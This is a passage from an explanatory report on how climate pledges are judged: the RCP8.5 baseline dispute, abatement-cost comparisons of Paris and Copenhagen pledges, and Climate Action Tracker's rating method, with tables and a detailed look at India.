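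Hausfather and Peters criticised the use of "business as usual" as a label for RCP8.5 in *Nature* in 2020. They argued that coal use seemed to have peaked and that current policies would lead to about 3 °C of warming by 2100, not the 5 °C expected under RCP8.5. They also feared that presenting the worst case as the likely one would encourage defeatism and exaggerate the cost of action. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), a Canadian research group, summarises the exchange that followed.

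Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy replied that scenarios are planning tools, not predictions. Woodwell Climate Research Center's *“Worst case” CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk* quotes them as writing that "if RCP8.5 did not exist, we'd have to create it." They found that total CO2 emissions since 2005 were within 1 per cent of RCP8.5, and that RCP8.5 would remain the closest match in 2030. By 2050, projections derived from IEA figures fell between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5. They preferred RCP8.5 because warming may release extra carbon from natural sources, which the IEA's figures leave out.

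Hausfather and Peters answered that the match depended on very uncertain estimates of emissions from land clearing. Schwalm and colleagues had assumed that these emissions would rise, whereas they fall in the RCP scenarios. Schwalm and colleagues replied that land-clearing emissions had repeatedly failed to peak when forecasters said they would, and that the amount of CO2 reaching the atmosphere is what matters.

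Their 1 per cent match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all the RCP scenarios use actual emissions up to 2005 and so had only fifteen years to diverge. The rapid growth of earlier years also masks a recent slowdown in a running total.

Emissions rose by 30 per cent, or about 2.7 per cent a year, in the decade before RCP8.5 appeared, but have grown more slowly since. The IEA puts the growth of energy-related emissions since 2010 at around 1.1 per cent a year. Even that pace would multiply emissions by about 2.7 if it lasted until 2100. Stronger evidence against RCP8.5 is that growth is still slowing. Dafnomilis and colleagues think that the combined emissions of their 25 countries could peak in 2026. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* puts the chance that emissions in 2100 will exceed those of SSP5-8.5, the successor to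 RCP8.5, at well below 1 per cent. Schwalm and colleagues had cited an earlier estimate of 35 per cent for RCP8.5. In 2026 the modellers preparing scenarios for the next major UN climate assessment dropped the pathway as implausible, citing cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent emissions.

The slowdown took place in a world with climate policies, so it doesn't prove what would have happened without them. But RCP8.5 was near the top of the no-policy range from the start, so it was never a good central estimate. An engineer designing a sea wall has good reason to plan for a very high scenario, but judging a pledge against the same scenario makes the pledge look more ambitious than it is.

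### How the starting point changes the effect of Paris

The modellers' new medium scenario, which roughly follows current policies, leads to 2.8 °C of warming by 2100. Hausfather and colleagues calculate that this is 1.7 °C less than under RCP8.5 but about 0.7 °C less than under the average no-policy scenario, which reaches roughly 3.5 °C. About 1 °C of the apparent progress therefore comes from using RCP8.5 as the baseline. The 0.7 °C estimate may be slightly too low because many of the no-policy scenarios date from the late 2010s and already include some of the fall in clean-energy costs.

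Niklas Höhne of NewClimate Institute credits the Paris Agreement with investment and reforms that "would simply not have happened without it", as Common Dreams (2025) reported. He was comparing the Climate Action Tracker's current-policy estimate for 2015 with its estimate ten years later, which was about 1 °C lower. His comparison avoids the inflated starting point of RCP8.5 but, like Stiell's before-and-after comparison, can't isolate the agreement's effect.

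Hausfather and colleagues think that clean energy would probably have become cheaper even without the Paris Agreement, and that expected emissions would have fallen as a result. They also point out that governments helped lower its cost. German and Japanese subsidies made solar panels cheaper in the 1990s and 2000s, and Chinese investment did so later. Much of the credit may therefore belong to climate and industrial policies other than the Paris Agreement.

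### Comparing a pledge with the one before it

A pledge can also be compared with the same country's previous pledge. This comparison needs no counterfactual and fits the Paris Agreement's rule that each pledge must go further than the last.

The latest round of pledges is disappointing by this test. The IEA calculates the yearly change in global energy-related CO2 emissions that each round implies.

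| Round of pledges | Implied yearly change |
|---|---|
| First round, 2016 | 0.6% rise |
| Revised 2030 targets, around the 2021 Glasgow talks | about 1% fall |
| New round, 2024 to 2035 | 0.4% rise |
| New round, if countries also meet their conditional targets | 0.3% fall |

The IEA concludes that the new pledges do not imply significantly faster emissions cuts than the Glasgow ones, and on these figures the cuts are slower. This is probably partly because the IEA no longer counts the United States' abandoned commitments, so the remaining countries' pledges may have weakened less than the totals suggest. The developing economies' pledges improved slightly, from an implied emissions rise of 2.7 per cent a year to 2.6 per cent.

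A later target year can make a new pledge look stronger than it is. Hooijschuur and colleagues find that the new pledges would bring world emissions in 2035 about 2.5 billion tonnes below the level pledged for 2030, but countries have five more years to make that cut. Comparing the pace of emissions cuts is fairer. The next table uses the midpoint where a country pledged a range, and assumes that each country exactly meets its 2030 target.

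| Country | Cut by 2030 | Cut by 2035 | Points per year, base year to 2030 | Points per year, 2030 to 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (from 2005) | 40–45% | 45–50% | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Japan (from 2013) | 46% | 60% | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| United Kingdom (from 1990) | 68% | 81% | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Australia (from 2005) | 43% | 62–70% | 1.7 | 4.6 |

All four countries promised a bigger cut than before, but Canada's pledge implies slower cuts after 2030, while Australia's implies much faster ones.

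A country's previous pledge is a poor measure of a new one's ambition if that earlier pledge was too easy or too hard to meet. Russia has tightened its target several times and is still on track to meet it without new policies. Canada's policies fall short even of its 2030 target, so it would need new ones to meet its 2035 target, which is only slightly stricter. Australia's 2035 target is much stricter than its 2030 target, but its existing policies might be enough to meet it if emissions are at the low end of the projected range. The low end assumes that Australia gets 82 per cent of its electricity from renewables by 2030, which Dafnomilis and colleagues call optimistic.

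## Measuring a pledge by what it costs

Cutting emissions by 20 million tonnes is easier for a country with many old coal plants than for one that already runs on hydropower. Comparing a pledge with projected emissions gives the size of the reduction but not its difficulty, so economists also estimate what the pledge costs.

### Three measures of cost

The marginal abatement cost is the cost of the last and most expensive tonne that a country must cut to reach its target. The total cost covers all the tonnes cut, and economists usually state it as a share of GDP. The implied carbon price is the tax per tonne that would lead firms and households to cut just enough to meet the target. In a simple model it equals the marginal abatement cost, because a firm facing a $30 tax makes every cut that costs less than $30 and pays the tax on its remaining emissions.

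Suppose two countries would each emit 100 million tonnes (Mt) in 2035 without any effort, and each pledges to cut that by 20 per cent. One is poor and burns coal in old plants. The other is rich and already gets its electricity from dams, so it has to start with expensive cuts in industry and transport.

| | Coal country | Hydro country |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first 10 Mt | $10 a tonne | $60 a tonne |
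| Cost of the next 10 Mt | $30 a tonne | $140 a tonne |
| Marginal cost | $30 a tonne | $140 a tonne |
| Total cost | $0.4 billion | $2 billion |
| GDP | $100 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Total cost as a share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Which pledge takes more effort depends on the measure. The hydro country pays nearly five times as much to cut its last tonne of emissions, but the coal country gives up twice as large a share of its income.

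### The first Paris pledges

*Economic tools to promote transparency and comparability in the Paris Agreement* (Aldy, Pizer and colleagues, 2016) estimates the cost of the first Paris pledges with four models of the world's energy system and economy (DNE21+, GCAM, MERGE and WITCH). Each model projects emissions without the pledges, then applies a carbon price in each country just high enough to cut emissions to the promised level. The table gives average results for 2025 to 2030 from DNE21+, which belongs to Japan's Research Institute of Innovative Technology for the Earth (RITE).

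| | Change from 1990 | Cut from BAU | Marginal cost per tonne | Total cost, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | −35% | 32% | $177 | 0.59% |
| Russia | −29% | 9% | $4 | 0.23% |
| United States | −18% | 35% | $109 | 0.42% |
| Japan | −13% | 20% | $283 | 0.47% |
| South Africa | +50% | 26% | $19 | 2.11% |
| China | +338% | 4% | $1 | −0.20% |
| India | +389% | 0% | $0 | 0.00% |

Russia ranks second when pledges are measured against 1990 emissions, but close to last on marginal cost. Japan has the highest marginal cost but only the fourth-largest cut from BAU, because its economy already emits little and has fewer cheap ways left to cut emissions. South Africa has by far the highest total cost, although its marginal cost is only $19 per tonne.

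South Africa's figure is high mainly because other countries' pledges reduce demand for its coal. Total cost therefore measures a country's burden, which can differ greatly from its effort. McKibbin, Morris and Wilcoxen (2010), in *Comparing Climate Commitments*, had found the same problem with pledges made around the 2009 Copenhagen climate talks. In their model, the oil exporters of OPEC had no carbon price but suffered heavy losses because other countries bought less oil. The United States had the third-highest carbon price in the model but almost no loss of consumption.

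The four models' estimates also differ. Japan's marginal cost is $283 a tonne in DNE21+, $91 in GCAM and $43 in MERGE, and South Africa's total cost ranges from 0.01 to 2.11 per cent of GDP. But in every model, marginal costs are higher in the United States, the EU and Japan (WITCH does not report Japan's) than in the four other countries, though in MERGE South Africa's is within a dollar of the United States'.

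It is less clear whether richer countries promised proportionately more. Aldy and colleagues estimate that marginal cost rises by 1.1 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in income per person. They estimate that total cost rises by 0.42 per cent, but they cannot rule out that the true figure is zero.

All these estimates assume that each government meets its pledge as cheaply as possible, with one carbon price across the whole economy. In practice, governments use subsidies, standards and exemptions, which usually cost more. The estimates also leave out benefits such as cleaner air.

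### The pledges for 2035

RITE has since used DNE21+ to estimate the cost of the pledges for 2035. *Analyses on Japanese Emissions Reduction Scenarios and Policy Trends* (Akimoto, 2026) gives the results for 18 economies, and the table shows 11 of them.

| | Marginal cost per tonne | Total cost, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | $688 | 8.9% |
| United Kingdom | $484 | 1.6% |
| Russia | $418 | 25.7% |
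| South Korea | $345 | 0.9% |
| United States (abandoned pledge) | $287 | 1.3% |
| Japan | $268 | 0.8% |
| European Union | $158 | 1.5% |
| Australia | $133 | 2.3% |
| Canada | $130 | 1.9% |
| Türkiye | $42 | 0.8% |
| China | $38 | 0.2% |

This table's estimate that Russia's pledge would cost a quarter of its economy seems to result from a misreading. RITE lists the pledge as a cut of 65 to 67 per cent from 1990, but Russia promised to limit its emissions to 65 to 67 per cent of the 1990 level, which is a cut of only 33 to 35 per cent. Dafnomilis and colleagues expect Russia to meet the pledge with its existing policies.

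For China's figure, RITE assumed that emissions would peak at the model's baseline level for 2030, because the pledge doesn't specify a peak. If emissions peak lower, the target is stricter and should cost more.

RITE's *Systems Analysis Group* (2026) warns that no single indicator is enough to judge which pledges are fair and recommends using several. For the first Paris pledges, RITE (2015) scored countries on seven indicators, including emissions per person, energy prices and both cost measures. On each one, the best performer got 1 and the worst got 0. These scores are sensitive to outliers. If RITE scored the total costs for 2035 this way, Russia would get 1 because of its mistaken figure, Thailand would get about 0.35, and none of the other 16 economies would get much more than 0.2.

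### Were China's and India's 2009 pledges business as usual?

Shortly before the Copenhagen talks, China pledged to cut its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP, or carbon intensity, by 40 to 45 per cent between 2005 and 2020. India pledged 20 to 25 per cent. Analysts immediately disagreed about whether either pledge required any effort.

Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, concluded that China's pledge did not go beyond business as usual. In *Assessing China's Carbon-Cutting Proposal*, he pointed to projections by the IEA, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) and China's own Energy Research Institute, all of which already showed carbon intensity falling by at least 40 per cent.

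Stern and Jotzo (2010), in *How Ambitious are China and India's Emissions Intensity Targets?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They used data on 85 countries to separate each country's underlying energy efficiency from other influences on its energy use, such as its climate, fuels and mix of industries. They then assumed that China would keep closing its efficiency gap with the United States at the recent pace of about 2.5 per cent of the gap a year. On that assumption, China's carbon intensity would fall by only 24 per cent by 2020. Zhang (2011), in *Assessing China's carbon intensity pledge for 2020*, points out that McKibbin and colleagues assumed a similar fall of 26 per cent.

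The next table shows what the weaker end of China's pledge, a 40 per cent cut in intensity, would mean for emissions under each baseline. It assumes that the pledge does not change GDP.

| Baseline | Fall in intensity without the pledge | Emissions under the pledge, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| EIA | 46% | 11% higher |
| Energy Research Institute | 44% | 7% higher |
| IEA | 40% | the same |
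| Renmin University | 33% | 10% lower |
| McKibbin and colleagues | 26% | 19% lower |
| Stern and Jotzo | 24% | 21% lower |

Much of the disagreement was about existing policy. In 2006 China began a five-year programme to cut its energy use per unit of GDP by 20 per cent, and it closed tens of thousands of factories, power plants and production lines as part of it. Chandler and Wang (2009) objected in *Memo to Copenhagen* that the IEA's projection assumed these measures would continue, even though the programme was due to expire in 2010 and many provinces were fighting it. Levi agreed that the measures were important but counted them as business as usual because China had already adopted them. This is the cut-off-date problem again, so the two sides could have accepted each other's facts and still disagreed about the pledge.

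Older forecasts give some support to Chandler and Wang. *A Clear-Eyed Look at China's Climate Target*, by the American environmental group NRDC, calculates that an EIA forecast made about five years earlier implied that intensity would fall by only 22 per cent by 2020. Policy may explain much of the jump from 22 to 46 per cent, but Levi warned that forecasters had also changed their assumptions about China's growth and economic structure.

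Assumptions about growth also mattered, because intensity tends to fall faster when the economy grows quickly. According to Levi, slower assumed growth accounts for a large part of the gap between Renmin University's 33 per cent and the higher Chinese projection. An intensity pledge is therefore harder to keep in a slump, even though total emissions are lower.

The remaining disagreement was about which period of history to project forward. Carraro and Tavoni (2010), in VoxEU's *Looking ahead from Copenhagen*, measured how much carbon intensity fell for each 1 per cent rise in income per person, a ratio called an elasticity. They then used it to project intensity in 2020:

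intensity in 2020 ÷ intensity in 2005 = (income in 2020 ÷ income in 2005)^elasticity

Their results imply that income per person would be about 2.9 times its 2005 level. With an elasticity of −0.5, intensity would fall to 2.9^−0.5, or 59 per cent, of its 2005 level.

| Elasticity | Where it comes from | Fall in intensity by 2020 | Cut in emissions needed for a 42.5% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | China, 1988–2008 | 41% | 2% |
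| −0.3 | China, 2004–2008 | 27% | 21% |
| −0.25 | South Korea at similar incomes | 23% | 25% |

Carraro and Tavoni give the last two cuts as 26 and 33 per cent, apparently because they divided by the target instead of the baseline. The table divides by the baseline, as is usual. On either calculation, the same pledge could be almost empty or quite demanding, and they did not decide which.

Stern and Jotzo also found that China's intensity would fall by 38 per cent if efficiency kept improving at its average rate since 1971, close to the 41 per cent that Carraro and Tavoni got from a long period. But Stern and Jotzo thought this unlikely, because China had started out as one of the world's least efficient economies and its catching up had slowed since 2000. Their argument is plausible, and data available at the time supported it. That December, Stern noted in a blog post, *What is Business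 as Usual for China and India?* (2010), that a set of leading models had on average projected a 25 per cent fall in China's intensity between 2000 and 2010. Intensity had in fact risen in the first half of that decade.

For India, the same method made the pledge look easy. Stern and Jotzo's preferred baseline had intensity falling by 29 per cent, more than India had promised. Their estimate dropped to 2 per cent if they assumed that efficiency would improve as slowly as it had since 1971. Tavoni (2010), in *Assessing the climate pledges of China and India*, likewise found that India would miss its target if intensity fell only as fast as it had between 1990 and 2005. In about half the models he examined, China and India would need extra effort to keep their pledges. India's target was also harder to assess because it covered other greenhouse gases, for which the data were poor.

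Both countries beat their pledges, according to their governments. China reported that its carbon intensity was about 48 per cent lower in 2020 than in 2005, and India reported a fall of about 36 per cent in its emissions intensity.

The Chinese result is closest to the EIA's 46 per cent, but it doesn't prove Levi right. The EIA's projection included policies, and China went on to adopt more of them, so the projection's accuracy doesn't show what would have happened without them. Chandler and Wang had urged other governments to accept the offer quickly so that China would write it into its next five-year plan. If the pledge helped to keep the efficiency programme going, it had real depth, even though forecasters had expected the programme to continue. There is a stronger case that India's pledge was shallow, because Stern and Jotzo's main baseline already met the pledge and the actual fall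 far exceeded it. But India also adopted climate and energy policies during the decade, so its record isn't conclusive either.

### Why cost still depends on a baseline

A model calculates the cost of a pledge from a projection of emissions without it, so any error in the baseline causes an error in the cost, often a proportionally larger one. The hydro country's target is 80 Mt. If its emissions without any effort would have been 90 Mt instead of 100 Mt, it needs only the cheapest 10 Mt of cuts. Its marginal cost drops from $140 to $60 a tonne and its total cost from $2 billion to $0.6 billion. Lowering the baseline by 10 per cent reduces the total cost by 70 per cent because the cuts the country no longer has to make are the most expensive ones.

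The models in the 2016 study used different kinds of baseline. DNE21+ left existing explicit climate policies out of its baseline, which gave countries credit for them. GCAM left out policies adopted after 2010. WITCH used the government's own BAU figure where a pledge contained one, so a government that exaggerated its baseline could also have changed its measured cost.

Cost is also a poor measure of how far a target exceeds business-as-usual emissions. Akimoto (2021) puts the marginal cost of the first Paris pledges of China, India, Türkiye and Ukraine at zero. A target 1 Mt above business as usual and a target 500 Mt above it would both have zero marginal cost, though only the second creates a large surplus.

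A different problem is that technology can change the cost of a pledge after a government has made it. For Japan's 2040 target, a 73 per cent cut from 2013, RITE estimates that the last tonne of reductions costs $301 if clean technologies advance quickly and $538 if they only follow current trends. The slower scenario also assumes that Japanese industry reacts more strongly to high energy prices.

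Something similar may already have happened in Europe. The EU first promised to cut its emissions by 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, and RITE put the marginal cost at $210 a tonne. The EU's 2035 pledge is a cut of at least 66 per cent, but RITE puts its marginal cost at $158. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure included Britain and RITE has since expanded its model from about 300 technologies to 500. But if cheaper solar panels and batteries explain part of the fall, a much stricter pledge now looks less demanding than the old one did.

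To judge how much a government was willing to take on, an analyst should therefore use the costs the government could reasonably have expected when it made the pledge. Later costs show how hard the pledge was to keep. A government that promised an expensive cut and then benefited from cheap solar power made a demanding pledge, even if keeping it took little effort.

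## Climate Action Tracker ratings

Two research organisations, Climate Analytics and NewClimate Institute, run the Climate Action Tracker, which publishes the best-known ratings of climate pledges and covers about 40 countries. It compares each country's policies and targets with what the Paris Agreement's 1.5 °C limit would require, so a poor rating means the country is doing too little by that standard. The ratings don't measure what a pledge costs or how far it departs from business as usual.

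### How the Tracker rates a country

Climate Action Tracker's *CAT rating methodology* uses two benchmarks. A modelled domestic pathway is the path a country's emissions would take if the world met a temperature goal at the lowest total cost. A fair-share pathway is what the country should contribute under published principles of equity, whether by cutting emissions at home or paying for cuts elsewhere.

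| Component | What the Tracker assesses | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and action | Projected emissions under current policies | Domestic pathway for most developed countries, fair share for most developing ones |
| Domestic or supported target | Promised emissions at home, with foreign help if the country needs it | Domestic pathway |
| Fair-share target | What the country promises to do with its own resources | Fair share |
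| Climate finance | Money for emission cuts in other countries | Mainly the country's fair-share obligations |

For a country that could expect foreign support, the second component is its conditional pledge. If it has no conditional pledge, the Tracker uses its unconditional pledge for this component too.

The finance rating applies mainly to rich countries. It depends on how much a government gives, whether the amount is rising, whether the government has promised more, and whether it has stopped funding fossil fuel projects overseas. A good finance rating can improve the rating of the fair-share target.

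The Tracker then averages the two target ratings, and averages the result with the policy rating. A country that falls between two bands gets the worse one. Net-zero targets don't count towards the overall rating, because the Tracker considers near-term action decisive. Forests don't count either, since the carbon they absorb varies a lot from year to year and a fire can release it.

| Rating | Warming if every country took the same approach |
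|---|---|
| 1.5 °C Paris Agreement compatible | Consistent with the 1.5 °C limit |
| Almost sufficient | Below 2 °C, but not well below |
| Insufficient | 2 to 3 °C |
| Highly insufficient | 3 to 4 °C |
| Critically insufficient | Above 4 °C |

Countries take the same approach when their targets or policies are equally demanding relative to their own benchmarks, even if their percentage cuts differ. The Tracker gives warming figures for its ratings of targets and policies, but not for the overall rating, because that combines several different measures.

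### Building the benchmarks

Climate Action Tracker's *Modelled domestic pathways* explains how the Tracker derived its pathways from 414 scenarios produced by 13 global models. The Tracker excluded scenarios that relied on removing more carbon dioxide from the air than seemed sustainable, such as more than 3.6 billion tonnes a year through new forests. In September 2023 it began switching to a newer set of scenarios.

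The models give results for five large regions, so the Tracker divides each region's emissions among its countries. For most sectors, it assumes that a country's emissions per unit of GDP move gradually from their 2015 level to the regional level in 2100. For farming, it holds each country's share of regional emissions at its 2015 level. The Tracker then takes the median result of the scenarios for each level of warming as the threshold for that level.

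This procedure is lenient towards economies that start with high emissions. Suppose two countries have equal GDP throughout, but in 2015 one emits 8 tonnes per $10,000 of GDP and the other 2 tonnes. If the region reaches 0.5 tonnes in 2100, the formula gives them 4.2 and 1.4 tonnes in 2035. The first country's share of their combined emissions falls only from 80 to 74 per cent in twenty years. The formula may be a reasonable guide to how quickly an economy can change, but it does not account for fairness. The Tracker also warns that the models underestimate how soon rich countries could reach net zero.

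The Tracker collects published estimates of each country's fair share of climate effort. These estimates are based on different principles, including responsibility for past emissions, ability to pay, and equal emissions per person. Together they give a range for each country. Climate Action Tracker's *Comparability of effort* explains that each section of the range corresponds to the warming that would follow if all governments were equally ambitious relative to their own ranges.

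A hypothetical world with only two countries shows why that step matters. Studies put country A's fair emissions at 20 to 80 million tonnes (Mt) and country B's at 60 to 140 Mt.

| | Country A | Country B | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest study | 20 Mt | 60 Mt | 80 Mt |
| 1.5 °C threshold, a quarter of the way up | 35 Mt | 80 Mt | 115 Mt |
| 2 °C threshold, halfway up | 50 Mt | 100 Mt | 150 Mt |
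| Most generous study | 80 Mt | 140 Mt | 220 Mt |

If each country could pick the study it liked best, both could claim to be doing their fair share while together emitting 220 Mt, nearly twice what the 1.5 °C limit allows. Putting both at the same point in their ranges prevents this.

### Why fair share was not enough

From its start in 2009 until 2021, the Tracker rated only targets, and only against fair share. Climate Action Tracker's *Redefining climate action* explains that the world by then had so little of its carbon budget left that every country needed to start decarbonising immediately. Yet many fair-share studies allowed some countries to keep emitting at high levels.

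Fair-share ratings were a poor guide to what either poor or rich countries should do within their own borders. Climate Action Tracker's *CAT rating methodology* (2021) gives The Gambia, Ethiopia and Kenya as examples of countries that had good fair-share ratings although their emissions were steady or rising. Many rich countries would have had to cut emissions to around zero within a decade or less to meet their fair shares entirely at home, which the Tracker thought highly unlikely.

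The difference between a country's domestic pathway and its fair share indicates who should pay for emissions cuts. If a rich country's domestic pathway allows 60 Mt and its fair share is 20 Mt, it should fund 40 Mt of cuts abroad. A poor country with a pathway of 50 Mt and a fair share of 90 Mt should receive support for 40 Mt of cuts.

The overhaul also added policies to the rating, so a government could no longer earn a good rating with promises alone. Under the 2021 rule, the Tracker judged policies by whichever benchmark favoured the country. It now words the rule in terms of whether a country needs support, but this will usually give the same result, because fair share is normally the stricter benchmark for rich countries and the looser one for poor countries.

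One drawback is that a poor country's overall rating now depends partly on a pathway it may be unable to afford. The Tracker says that such countries need outside help, but a country can still get a low rating for its supported target even if nobody has offered that support.

### India

Climate Action Tracker's *India*, updated in September 2026, rates the country "Highly insufficient" overall. India has two main targets for 2030. It promises to cut emissions per unit of GDP to 45 per cent below the 2005 level, which the Tracker treats as the unconditional pledge. It also promises that, with foreign support, half of its power-generating capacity will not use fossil fuels.

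| Component | Emissions in 2030, billion tonnes | Benchmark | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies and action | 4.5–4.6 | Fair share | Insufficient |
| Conditional target | 4.7–4.8 | Domestic pathway | Highly insufficient |
| Unconditional target | 4.8 | Fair share | Insufficient |
| Climate finance | – | – | Not applicable |

With the bands numbered from 1 for "Critically insufficient" to 5 for "1.5 °C compatible", India's targets score 2 and 3, which average 2.5. Averaging that with 3 for policies gives 2.75. The Tracker rounds down, so India is in band 2 instead of band 3, where ordinary rounding would have put it.

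The conditional target lowers India's rating, and India met it in July 2025, five years early. The target was weak partly because it was set for capacity, which is a poor measure of how much electricity power stations generate. Climate Action Tracker's *India* (2026) reports that renewables, including large dams, make up about half of India's capacity but generate only around 26 per cent of its electricity. Coal still supplies about 70 per cent.

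India's unconditional target shows how a rating can improve without the pledge requiring new effort. India's first pledge, to cut emissions intensity by 33 to 35 per cent, would have allowed emissions of 5.7 to 5.8 billion tonnes in 2030. According to Climate Action Tracker's *India*, the 2022 update lowered that to 4.8 billion and lifted the fair-share rating from "Highly insufficient" to "Insufficient". But existing policies would already cut intensity by 47 to 49 per cent, so the update removed most of the slack in the old target without requiring further action.

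India's target is only 0.2 to 0.3 billion tonnes above its projected emissions, and the Tracker has raised its projection with each recent update. If it raised the projection by about another 5 per cent, India would need new policies to meet the same target. The target in tonnes also depends on how India measures its GDP.

In April 2026 India pledged to cut emissions intensity by 47 per cent and reach 60 per cent non-fossil capacity by 2035. The Tracker estimates that the intensity target would allow 6.32 billion tonnes of emissions, almost a third more than the 2030 target. Allowed emissions per unit of GDP fall by less than 4 per cent between the two targets, which implies economic growth of about 6.4 per cent a year. Climate Action Tracker's *India already on track to meet new 2035 target* projects that the country will reach 60 per cent non-fossil capacity by 2030 or sooner under existing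 policies. The gap between India's pledges and its 1.5 °C domestic pathway would double, from about 1.9 billion tonnes in 2030 to 3.9 billion in 2035.

### Why a good rating can go with a shallow pledge

India's 2035 pledge is both shallow and inadequate, but a pledge can be one without being the other. In the next table, depth is how far a target requires emissions to fall below the level projected under current policy.

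| | Poor country | Rich country |
|---|---|---|
| Projected emissions under current policy | 60 Mt | 200 Mt |
| Target | 70 Mt | 110 Mt |
| Depth | None | 90 Mt |
| Fair share for 1.5 °C | 80 Mt | 20 Mt |
| Target compared with fair share | 10 Mt below | 90 Mt above |

The poor country gets the top fair-share rating for a target it would meet without new effort, while the rich country gets a bad rating despite promising to cut its projected emissions by almost half. Both ratings are correct, because the poor country is staying within its fair share and the rich country isn't. But the ratings don't measure whether a target requires new effort, so anyone who takes "Insufficient" to mean "requires no new effort" would misjudge both countries.

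Ethiopia resembles the poor country. It had a good fair-share rating in 2021, and the 2025 study of major emitters found that its existing policies were enough to meet its 2030 target. The domestic pathway makes it harder for a country to get a good overall rating with a target that its existing policies already meet.

### From national pledges to global warming

The Climate Action Tracker also adds up its country results to estimate how much the world will warm. If a country's 2030 or 2035 target is weaker than its current policies, the Tracker uses the country's projected emissions in this estimate instead of the target. For India in 2030, it uses 4.5 to 4.6 billion tonnes instead of the 4.8 billion the pledge allows. The Tracker doesn't make this substitution in its ratings, so it still rates India's pledge on the 4.8 billion.

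Climate Action Tracker's *Global emissions and temperature* describes the remaining steps. The countries that the Tracker assesses individually produced 81 per cent of world emissions in 2010, excluding land use. For the others, the Tracker uses a separate estimate of their pledges or a business-as-usual baseline. Most targets end long before 2100, so it extends each path to that year by assuming that relative effort stays constant. If a region's emissions are higher than in 70 per cent of published scenarios in the last target year, the Tracker assumes they stay at that percentile for the rest of the century. Finally, it adds emissions from shipping, aviation and deforestation and runs the total through a simplified climate model.

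The November 2026 update gives these results:

| Scenario | Warming in 2100 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 2.7 °C | 2.2–3.4 °C |
| 2030 and 2035 targets | 2.6 °C | 2.1–3.2 °C |
| Those targets plus binding long-term targets | 2.1 °C | 1.7–2.6 °C |
| All announced targets, including net zero | 1.9 °C | 1.5–2.4 °C |

Because of the substitution, the second scenario can differ from the first only where targets are stricter than current policy. The 0.1 °C difference therefore suggests that meeting all the near-term targets would lower warming only slightly below the level projected under existing policies. Pledges may have reduced warming by more than this, because the 2.7 °C projection already includes the effects of laws passed to meet earlier pledges, such as the European Union's "Fit for 55" package.

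The difference is also imprecise because both figures are rounded, so the true gap could be anything from almost zero to almost 0.2 °C. The current-policy figure was previously also 2.6 °C. The Tracker attributes the rise mostly to updated historical data and refined projections, so the gap opened without any strengthening of the near-term targets. The difference can still be meaningful despite the wide ranges in the table, because much of the uncertainty is about how the climate responds to emissions, which affects every scenario similarly. A tenth of a degree isn't trivial either, since the Tracker estimates that removing all of the United States' targets, including net zero, adds only 0.06 to 0.07 °C.

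The binding long-term targets account for most of the improvement in the table, lowering projected warming by half a degree. They are also the hardest promises to test today, because most of the action they require is due after 2035.

### When the benchmark moves

A pledge can also move closer to its benchmark because the benchmark has changed. When UNEP replaced its pathway, the 2035 gap fell from 25 to 16 billion tonnes, assuming countries meet all their pledges, including conditional ones. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to the UNEP report, points out that the old pathway limited peak warming to about 1.6 °C, while the new one allows 1.7 to 1.8 °C.

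In the new pathway, emissions cuts start in 2025, with about an even chance of bringing warming back to 1.5 °C by 2100. According to the UNEP summary reprinted by Desdemona Despair, this would require removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the atmosphere over the century, about eight years' worth of present emissions. Nobody knows whether removal on that scale is possible. The modellers did limit near-term growth in wind, solar, nuclear and carbon storage to fit current trends and planned projects.

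The new benchmark allows more tonnes of emissions but requires faster cuts. Emissions would have to fall by 5.7 per cent a year from 2025 to 2035, compared with 5.0 per cent a year from 2019 under the earlier benchmark for 2030. UNEP also gives a range of 30 to 60 per cent around its 45 per cent cut for 2035, which is about 9 billion tonnes in either direction, as much as the change of pathway. If the goal is to stay below 2 °C instead, the same pledges fall short by only 6 billion tonnes.

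The position may have worsened since 2025. That year's report put the gap to the 1.5 °C pathway at 23 billion tonnes, according to Global Issues' *Deliver Emission Cuts, or Risk Locking the World Into ‘Catastrophic Warming’* (2025). If that figure also assumed that countries would meet their conditional pledges, the gap to the old pathway has grown by 2 billion tonnes, while the published gap has shrunk by 7 billion.

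The Tracker has also changed its benchmark. In its new "Paris-aligned" pathways, warming peaks at around 1.7 °C in the 2040s and falls below 1.5 °C by 2100, ideally to 1.2 or 1.3 °C. If these pathways allow more emissions in 2035 than the old ones, and the Tracker uses them to reset its country thresholds, some countries could move up a rating band without changing their pledges or policies.

Collective delay can therefore make a weak pledge look closer to adequate. A single government has little incentive to exploit this, since its own emissions hardly affect the global pathway, but the effect makes ratings from different years hard to compare. UNEP publishes the gap to both pathways, which is a good solution because readers can see how much of the change comes from the benchmark.

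### The dispute over fair shares

According to a memorandum on climate law (IGSD 2023), international environmental law has no single accepted definition of a fair share. The formula used to calculate a country's fair share can affect its rating more than anything its government does.

The climate researcher Yann Robiou du Pont and colleagues argue that many equity assessments favour countries whose emissions are already high. This happens when a formula starts from each country's current emissions and moves only gradually towards a fair distribution. Suppose two countries with equal populations emit 90 and 30 Mt in 2025 and are allowed a combined 72 Mt in 2035.

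| How analysts divide the 72 Mt | High emitter | Low emitter |
|---|---|---|
| Equal emissions per person immediately | 36 Mt | 36 Mt |
| Gradual move to equal emissions, starting in 2025 | 45 Mt | 27 Mt |
| The same, restarted in 2030 after neither country has cut | 49.5 Mt | 22.5 Mt |

The gradual versions take twenty years to reach equal emissions per person. Starting from current emissions gives the high emitter an extra 9 Mt in 2035. If neither country cuts anything and analysts restart the calculation five years later, the high emitter gains another 4.5 Mt, all of it taken from the low emitter's share. Robiou du Pont and colleagues want analysts to apply equity immediately. Rich countries would then face targets they could hardly meet at home, so they would have to pay for cuts elsewhere.

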